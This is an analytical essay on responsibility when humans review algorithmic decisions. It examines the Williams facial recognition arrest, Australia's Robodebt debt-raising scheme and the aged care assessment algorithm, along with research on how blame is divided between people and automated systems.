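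Elish was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and the French courts eventually held the companies responsible. In 2023 a court cleared Airbus and Air France because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). "Solely" seems too strong, since the pilots could have recovered from the stall, but the conviction shows that blame can move back up to designers and managers. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and both told reporters they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

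Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and months of inquiry had established the manufacturer's fault before the accidents became widely known. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a publicised accident, and that the operator's position also matters. Reviewers are badly placed because mandates present them as able to override the algorithm, so every error looks like one they should have stopped.

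### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Five months later a detective sent a blurred still from the security video for a facial recognition search. The Michigan State Police ran the search because Detroit had no trained examiner on duty, according to the Detroit police's *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review*. The software searched nearly 50 million photos and returned 243 possible matches. An old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, ranked ninth, CBS News reported in 2021. An analyst picked him from the list.

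The analyst's report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was not probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. A second detective put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not been in the shop. She picked Williams. A sergeant, the prosecutor's office and a magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his family and jailed him for about 30 hours. The second detective saw the mistake when he watched a recording of the interrogation, and prosecutors dropped the case.

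A person chose Williams over eight faces that the software had ranked higher, but a police officer told him that the computer had got it wrong. The later checks added little because none was independent. The contractor worked from the same poor footage, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that she already knew the software had produced a match. The officials who acted after her relied on her choice.

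DataWorks Plus sold the system, which used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing (Quartz). Green notes that representatives of all three companies blamed the investigation. DataWorks had not formally measured the system's accuracy or bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, told CBS News that the cause was "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

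Craig had also said that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used the software by itself, as the fuller quotation in Techdirt's *Detroit Police Chief Says Facial Recognition Software Involved In Bogus Arrest Is Wrong '96 Percent Of The Time'* (2020) shows, but Green cites the figure as the system's error rate. In *The videotaped deposition of James Craig* (2023), Craig explained under oath that the top-ranked face is usually the wrong person and that a trained analyst has to find the right one. This weakens his defence of the technology, because if it works only when staff are careful, then careless staff are a failure of the system he ran.

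Craig testified that he made the final decision to buy Detroit's own facial recognition system. Green holds him and the vendors responsible on similar grounds, but the search that led to Williams ran on the state police's system, which DataWorks also supplied. Craig is more clearly responsible for the lack of rules. Detroit's police had used the state's system since 2016 but had no policy on it until April 2019, a month after the search. The department's own review concluded that the stricter policy it adopted later would have prevented the arrest, because that policy limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions.

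The consequences fell mostly on people below him, as the disciplinary records shown at his deposition indicate:

| Who | Part in the case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| First detective | Requested a search with a blurred image | Official reprimand |
| Second detective | Used a non-witness and sought the warrant | Williams sued him; Craig said on television in 2021 that the department had disciplined him, but in 2023 could not recall whether it had |
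| Lieutenant | Neglected her duty, according to the department | Two-day suspension |
| Captain | Commanded the precinct | Demotion, partly for other failings |
| Craig | Ran a department that used the technology without a policy | Williams sued him in his official capacity only; he retired in 2021 |
| Vendors | Supplied the software | Williams did not sue them |

In 2023 Craig's successor, James White, gave the same explanation for another false arrest, that of a pregnant woman. He blamed investigative lapses rather than the technology (Michigan Public, *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame*, 2023). Craig testified that White had signed off on the purchase of Detroit's system as assistant chief. The woman's lawsuit was the third to allege that the technology had led Detroit police to a false arrest (BridgeDetroit).

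### What the settlement changed

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000, according to Ed White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), aims to stop one weak identification from passing as support for another:

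- Police may not arrest someone on a facial recognition lead alone, or on a lead plus a lineup. They need further independent, reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a lineup because of a lead unless they have a separate, reliable reason to suspect the person.
- Only eyewitnesses may view photo lineups. The officer running one must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.
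- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead.
- The report on a lead must describe flaws in the image and say how many other photos of the same person the database holds. This matters because a newer photo of Williams was on file and, his complaint says, did not come up as a likely match.

The department also had to train its staff and audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed facial recognition leads. For four years, it may not weaken the new protections, and the court can enforce the agreement.

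These rules are much better than a general instruction to be careful, because they specify which evidence must be independent. But they mainly govern the staff who use the software, and the penalty for breaking the facial recognition policy is dismissal. The vendors are not parties to the agreement. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams was mostly satisfied but had wanted the police to stop using the technology altogether.

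### Experiments on dividing blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. One of them was driving, and the other could step in. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less, which fits Elish's theory. The case where both err resembles algorithmic review, where a harmful decision usually means the software made an error and the reviewer let it through. But a driver has seconds to act and a duty that everyone understands, so the result may not carry over to a caseworker.

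For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged a doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly reduce the doctor's judged liability. A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow the AI when it recommends standard treatment, even if she suspects that treatment is wrong for the patient.

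*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), the closest test involving public officials, found that an algorithm's advice did not change how much people blamed a judge, whether or not the judge agreed with it. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy had expected it to. Their two survey experiments, run on three representative US samples, also found no significant difference in blame between advice from an algorithm and advice from other sources.

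These results are evidence against the claim that the public always shifts blame from algorithms to reviewers. Judges may be a special case, because people already see them as fully responsible for their rulings. The blame officials expect may also matter more than what the public thinks. In Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions, judges followed lenient recommendations to share the blame. If reviewers believe that agreeing with the software protects them from blame, they will catch fewer of its errors, even if that belief is mistaken.

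### Why some reviewers deserve blame

A named decision-maker gives the affected person someone to question. Williams learned about the facial recognition search only because an officer mentioned the computer. He could then sue a particular detective along with the city, and through the lawsuit he obtained Craig's testimony about how the department had adopted the technology. If software had issued the warrant itself, he might have had less information. But a reviewer can answer only for her own part in the decision. The detective could explain his lineup but not why the software ranked Williams ninth.

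Some reviewers are also careless. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and the detective never checked this. He had months to do so and didn't need to understand the algorithm. He therefore had much more control than the pilots of Flight 447, and calling him a moral crumple zone would excuse too much. The complaint also alleges that the department never trained him as a detective, which is still relevant. Blaming one person need not reduce the blame another deserves, so he can deserve blame for the investigation while Craig deserves it for allowing searches without rules.

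Green goes further and argues that human oversight would make leaders and vendors less accountable even if it reliably controlled quality. Suppose software wrongly flags 1,000 claimants and caseworkers catch 950 of the errors. The agency could investigate the other 50 as separate lapses by caseworkers, and its director would never have to explain why the software made 1,000 errors. To that extent Green is right. But 950 people have kept their benefits, a large gain to weigh against some loss of accountability. The agency could also avoid that loss by reporting the 1,000 original errors as well as the 50 that got through, so that the review process provided evidence against the software.

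### Keeping responsibility with buyers and designers

Vendor liability would give companies a reason to test their software and to plan for hurried users. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, so blaming a careless reviewer would not help it. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not usually help someone who lost a benefit or spent a night in jail. In the United States, people harmed by automated benefit systems have sued vendors directly.

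Public bodies can also be liable for their own choices. Under the US civil rights law that Williams used, a claimant suing a city has to show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. Showing that an employee broke the law is not enough. This requirement directs attention to the institution, but it makes the case harder to win, particularly for someone without the ACLU's lawyers.

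Another option is to assign the duty to a senior official before anything goes wrong. Canada's directive on automated decisions makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme responsible for assessing the algorithm's impact. British financial regulators go further and can personally penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar duty in Detroit would have required a named commander to set rules and provide training before the first search in 2016, and to answer for their absence regardless of what the detectives did later. The commander could become a scapegoat in turn, so she would need the authority to stop the searches.

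Elish suggests changing what regulators certify. They now approve an autopilot as software, although in practice it works only in combination with a pilot. If they tested the two together, a handover that ordinary pilots cannot manage would count as a design defect. An agency could likewise test a fraud score with real caseworkers at their normal workload. If the caseworkers missed most of the score's errors, the agency would know before the first wrongful suspension that it could not fairly blame them.

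## Robodebt and the removal of human checking

In the cases so far, a person checked an algorithm's output badly or too late to correct it, but in Australia the government removed most of the checking. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, ran a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, had criticised the scheme's legality while it was running.

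People often cite Robodebt to argue for human oversight mandates. After a public inquiry reported on the scheme in 2023, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up its message as "There should have been a human in the loop", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Whether a human would have helped depends on what staff did before 2015, and on whether they could have refused to apply a bad rule.

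### From a compliance officer to a website

The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the data-matching was older than the scheme. DHS compared the annual pay that employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office with the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits reported to DHS. A mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported their earnings and received too much in benefits, but it could also mean that they had earned most of the money while they weren't claiming.

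Before 2015 a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt it could become a debt without anyone investigating.

| Step | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Find mismatches | DHS compared tax and benefit records once a year | DHS made the same comparison for several past years, and found 866,857 possible overpayments in the first three |
| Choose cases | Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment | DHS planned to pursue all 866,857, and from September 2016 sent 20,000 letters a week |
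| Seek an explanation | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient had to explain the mismatch on a website |
| Fill in missing details | The officer required the employer to supply them | The recipient had to find them |
| Decide without a good answer | The officer used the employer's details to work out whether a debt existed | Software averaged the employer's total, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty |

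The expected savings depended on this change. The government hoped that the package of measures containing Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. DHS therefore wanted as little contact with recipients as possible. It left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. In a case study for the Australasian Journal of Information Systems, Li, Namvar and colleagues describe the scheme's main purpose as cutting labour costs and recovering more overpayments.

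Recipients now had to disprove the debt. DHS wanted details of earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to contact a former boss and reveal that they had been on benefits. DHS also wrote to former recipients at old addresses, or through online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS had good reason to expect that most would never answer. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

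Answering honestly could also lead to a debt. People who logged in saw an employer's name and a total, and some confirmed the total because it was correct for the year. DHS did not warn them that it would spread the money evenly over whatever period the employer had given. It also did not explain in its debt notices how it had calculated the debt.

### The averaging error

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no income, so her truthful reports look false.

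The resulting debt depended on the payment rules, because benefits fall gradually as income rises. Suppose a recipient could earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would then reduce each payment by A$450. The woman owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights she would seem to owe A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

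Averaging works for people who earn the same amount throughout the period. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software could have divided the A$26,000 by 13, assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and found no debt. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. Even with exact dates, the average would be wrong for someone whose hours changed from week to week, and people who move on and off benefits often have uneven earnings.

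Students were particularly exposed because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. A student who finishes a degree in December and starts a job in January has no earnings in the first half of the tax year and a salary in the second. Averaging attributes half of that salary to the months when she was studying.

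The Social Security Act based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they were short of money. An average could not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Carney adds that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption that recipients had steady incomes. The software also sometimes counted the same earnings twice, because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and sometimes deleted income that people had declared.

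### Court orders, settlements and costs

By January 2017 there were many media reports about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, had received advice from its own lawyers in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It first gave the Ombudsman only a newer opinion, which accepted averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, DSS falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used the report to answer their critics. Tribunal members set aside individual debts,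 but DHS neither appealed nor changed its method.

Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, Masterton, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone.

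The second was a test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato. The government conceded on 25 November that her debt was unlawful. Two days later Justice Davies made orders ending the case, including a declaration that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Carney explains that decisions based on this information were legally "irrational" because no evidence supported them.

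Recipients had started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. The case, Prygodicz, is named after Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had enriched itself unjustly. The government then agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and about 381,000 people got back A$746 million. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, it settled the class action for A$112 million. In his 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

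The first settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and lawyers successfully appealed. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The settlement includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each.

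Parliament has since passed a law to protect those payments from tax and income tests. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records the final Senate vote on 17 September. AAP News reported that month that claimants should receive their money before the end of 2026. The company that funded the class action has taken a dispute over the payout to an appeals court, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

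Carney puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, roughly the A$1.751 billion in refunds and cancelled debts plus the two settlements. The settlements are costs in the usual sense, and so is the money spent running a scheme that never delivered its promised savings. The refunds and cancelled debts, which make up most of the total, are not, because the government had never shown that anyone owed that money.

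The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while the departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme, and Kathryn Campbell, who had led DHS. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

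### Would human reviewers have stopped it?

The Royal Commission, quoted by IDM, wrote of Robodebt that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission as calling the software "extremely rigid", because it could only follow its coded rules until someone changed them. An officer who learned that a recipient had lost her job in December could take that into account, but the software could do so only if she entered the right dates.

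Removing officers also removed a limit on the number of debts. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, DHS would have reviewed about 80,000 in four years. Even if every review had produced a false debt, the total would have been about a tenth of the 794,000 that Carney counts. DHS could have hired more officers to apply the same bad rule, but each one would have reduced the savings the scheme was meant to produce.

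Others blame the rule and the officials who protected it. Paul Henman, a social policy scholar, subtitled a 2025 article "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". Carney places the article among works on an "overly responsive" public service, one too eager to give ministers what they want. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025) describes how senior public servants cast doubt on legal and policy advice and sidelined people who raised concerns. On this view, a reviewer who worked for the same managers would have been under the same pressure.

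Christian Porter, then attorney-general, also denied that removing human intervention had made the scheme illegal. He told a journalist that the legal defect lay in "the averaging of the data", according to HR Career's *Unlawful debts date back*, and admitted that the system before 2015 had also been an insufficient basis for raising debts. Porter had been social services minister during the scheme's early years, so he had an interest in the answer, but the declaration in Amato supports him on the law. The declaration concerns the evidence behind a decision, and an official who relied on the average alone would have had no better evidence than the software.

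Staff used averaging before 2015, but the Royal Commission found that they did so in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their actual earnings. That agreement provided some evidence of the person's real income. If a recipient said they had been out of work for half the year, the officer could ask the employer for details. Robodebt continued to use averaging but removed the staff checks that could show an average was wrong.

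The 2015 trials are the best evidence that adding people would not have been enough. DHS ran a pilot and then a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The Commission called the pilot's results "alarming", according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If those results held at full scale, 60% of planned cases would produce a debt that was probably inaccurate because it relied on averaging. DHS went ahead without properly evaluating either trial.

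Centrelink was making an older error long before Robodebt took officers out of the process, and their presence did not end it. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for Australia's Parliament, describes this practice, called income apportionment. When someone's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, Centrelink spread the earnings across both, even where the law did not permit it. In the briefing's hypothetical example, this creates an overpayment of A$62.70 across two fortnights. Officials have traced the practice to at least 1991 but do not know exactly when or why it began. DSS estimates that it could have affected 5.3 million debts and 2.9 million people.

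Apportionment also affected Robodebt. Some people avoided averaging by supplying payslips or bank statements, but Klapdor thinks many of their debts probably contain the apportionment error. These people did everything DHS asked and may still have received an unlawful bill. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the High Court has since found that officials can use a range of lawful methods to recalculate such debts.

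### What staff noticed and what they could do

Some staff recognised the problem immediately. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, collects their objections. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting policy director at DSS, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross told DHS that the proposal was inaccurate and probably unlawful, and Serena Wilson emailed her concerns about averaging, two years before she misled the Ombudsman. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

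Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at DHS, saw the consequences in individual files. In early 2016 she complained to her supervisor and an internal help desk that managers wanted officers to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", she wrote. In February 2017 she emailed Campbell, the head of the department, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about how much the process had changed. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that email.

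In January 2017, another Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to compare the software's results with evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. According to the Commission's account, which Self Employed Australia quotes, human services minister Alan Tudge dictated a response in less than 15 minutes without addressing the claim that debts were wrong, and a media statement dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect. Yet DHS was introducing a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

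Staff became more involved after that, but the bad debts continued. The website worked so poorly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. These workers lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and the Commission heard evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. A temporary worker may have helped someone who had kept her payslips, but without them the worker had no better evidence than the average. DHS continued to treat the average as sufficient evidence until November 2019.

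When DHS changed course, The New Daily's *‘Remarkable turnaround’* (2019) reported that staff would replace the computer-driven method. The more important change was that DHS now needed other proof of an overpayment. Staff also make mistakes when they calculate old debts by hand. Quality checkers found that only 62% of 506 manual recalculations were accurate, according to a document on the freedom of information site Right to Know. Those were apportionment cases covering long periods, so the figure does not measure how well staff handled Robodebt cases, but it weakens the case for manual review as a remedy.

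So many debts were wrong because of the rule, and automation was much of the reason there were so many. A lawful rule in the same software would have produced far fewer false debts, although the website's other faults would still have caused some. If the old staff had applied the new rule by hand, they would have produced false debts more slowly. The old process did better because officers had to look for evidence, had legal powers to get it from employers, and did not have to raise a debt when a recipient failed to reply.

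### Robodebt and Green's argument

Most Robodebt debts had no reviewer, so the case cannot directly test Green's claim that a reviewer makes people accept a flawed algorithm. It does support Green's view that an agency should justify an algorithm before relying on people to correct it. If a law had required a Centrelink officer to approve every debt, DHS could have complied by showing her the averaged income and a note that the recipient had not responded. An officer who followed the department's instructions would then have approved the debt. A law requiring meaningful human involvement would have worked better, but only if it let the officer examine the old records and reject the debt.

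DHS in effect gave recipients the job of checking the result. When the Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in 2018, officials defended averaging by saying that DHS used it only if a person had not taken the opportunity to provide information. This resembles what Green says about reviewers, because a safeguard that looked reasonable on paper helped to protect a bad method from criticism and made people who failed to use it seem responsible for their own debts. It is hard to say how much this defence reassured the Ombudsman, since DSS was also giving him false explanations.

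Taylor's complaint fits less well with the psychological part of the critique. Green emphasises that people defer to algorithms and struggle to recognise when the algorithms are wrong. Taylor recognised Robodebt's errors from the evidence in the files, much as the call screeners in Allegheny County noticed faulty scores when they had the original records. These errors were also easier to find than errors in a bail score, because a payslip can prove that an averaged income is wrong. Training Centrelink officers to resist automation bias would have done little while their managers told them to ignore such evidence.

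Robodebt also raises a difficulty for Green's preferred alternative, institutional oversight, which is supposed to stop a bad algorithm before it reaches individual cases. In Australia, government lawyers questioned the method before it began, Cabinet had to approve it, and the Ombudsman investigated its legality. None of these checks stopped the scheme, because officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and later deceived the Ombudsman about the legal advice. The Commission's proposed body for auditing automated decisions would help only if its auditors could examine the rules and case files themselves instead of relying on the agency's account.

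## Australia's aged care algorithm and the dispute over human override

Trained staff assess every applicant for aged care in Australia, but since November 2025 they have had almost no power to change the algorithm's result. Under the earlier Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government removed most of the people from the process. Green fears that people will accept a flawed algorithm because a reviewer can override it. In the aged care dispute, families, clinicians and a majority of the Senate demanded that the government restore the override it had removed.

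### From an assessor's answers to a funding class

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for care in older people's homes. An assessor interviews the applicant, usually in person, and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then puts the person in one of eight funding classes, refers them to a programme for people with lighter needs, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help at home.

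The algorithm works in three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefings released under freedom of information law. The first layer rates what the person can do, the second rates how well existing help meets their needs, and the third rates "compounding factors" that make the case harder than others like it. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but leave out the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas fitted to data from past assessments).

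Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known.

A second algorithm decides how long the person waits. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, lists its points:

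| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs home support urgently | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited over six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, two or three make it medium, and anything less is standard. A woman in Sydney who lives alone, has dementia and needs help at once gets four. Unless she is Indigenous or at risk of homelessness, she can't reach the urgent category however ill she is, except that since June 2026 anyone diagnosed with motor neurone disease gets all five points. At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were classed as urgent. Urgent cases should get care within a month, while the estimated wait for standard cases was seven to eight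 months.

### What changed on 1 November 2025

Support at Home began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. Under the Act, a human assessment delegate still makes the classification decision but must follow criteria in the Rules. The department concluded that these criteria did not allow the delegate to choose a classification other than the one the algorithm produced.

The department explained this in a new edition of the assessors' manual, due out the day before the programme started. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from, say, class 3 to class 4. The software kept its override function, which prompts assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers.

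The government put the change in writing but gave people little chance to object. Officials told the Senate that ministers had decided before the 2024–25 budget, well over a year earlier, to remove override. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could apply their own judgment to the results. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare that the finished system was a betrayal of what the group had intended.

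Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate provided "a point of check and balance". She said the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person. This checks only the inputs, and it would not count as human involvement under California's privacy regulations because the delegate has no authority to change the result.

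### The case for consistency

The department mainly argued for fairness between applicants. Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of approved packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

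The regional gap is good evidence of inconsistency, though part of the gap may reflect older or sicker populations in some regions. The unspent money is weaker evidence that assessors were too generous, since people may have been unable to find providers.

The budget is limited, so an override that gives one applicant more can leave less for others. Suppose A$20 million pays for 1,000 people at an average of A$20,000 each. If assessors raise the amount for 200 of them by A$5,000 each, the extra A$1 million would have paid for 50 other people. Assessors see the applicant but not the people still waiting, which is a reason not to let them set the amount.

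A formula can be consistent and still set the wrong funding amounts. If it gives too little weight to dementia, it will underfund everyone with dementia. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing addressed this concern in questions and answers it prepared for the launch, saying it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

Those data came from a 2023 trial, which the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed for the department. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside funding assessments but not set funding directly in its first year. It considered the option of leaving the final decision to a person important, and did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person, which was outside the review's scope. It also found that assessors had used the cognition tests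 very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

### Complaints and review figures

The algorithm's handling of dementia became one of the main complaints. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system independently of the department, argues that the algorithm gives too much weight at the start to physical tasks such as showering and dressing. Someone with dementia may be able to shower but not safely alone, and the algorithm may treat that person as independent. Telephone interviews, about 24% of the total, make this mistake more likely because the assessor can't watch the person move around at home.

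Families complained of lost services. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the partner of someone with a brain tumour writes that a reassessment moved the patient from level 3 of the old four levels to level 3 of the new eight. The couple could no longer afford the physiotherapy that kept the patient walking. HelloCare reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable.

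Such accounts show the harm a wrong result can do, but not how common wrong results are. The Inspector-General's evidence on their frequency consists of media coverage and anecdotal reports. Measuring the error rate would require separate evidence of what each person needed. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use.

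Requests for review give only a rough idea of how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, and many people with bad results never ask. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025. It had finalised 181 and changed 24 of those decisions, or 13%. Aged Care Guide later gave a fuller count of 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 without legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they affirmed or altered, but 24% of all the cases in that count.

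### Blaming the inputs

When newspapers reported the complaints, the department said that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on assessors to document their advice first. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, used almost the same words in Parliament in February 2026, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Pugh told the Senate that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it".

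The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* read the department's reply as blaming assessors. The publication asked the department whether it had intended this, but received no answer by its deadline. The department had not literally said that assessors caused the errors. Wrong answers from assessors can produce wrong results, but the independent MP Monique Ryan objected that an assessor's input might be right and the output still "entirely wrong". In the dementia example, the assessor could truthfully record that the applicant can shower, and the fault would lie in the weight the formula gives that answer.

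The assessors' position resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but with even less control, because they may have to accept errors that a caseworker with override power could correct. Assessors also have a reason to exaggerate an applicant's difficulties until the algorithm produces the class they think is right. Nobody would record this as an override, and it would corrupt the data the department uses to refine the formula.

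### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. MND Australia, a motor neurone disease charity, warned in its statement *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints could miss the algorithm's faults.

Opposition senator Anne Ruston then introduced a bill to restore human override, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors. Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. It would also require clearer decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since 1 November 2025.

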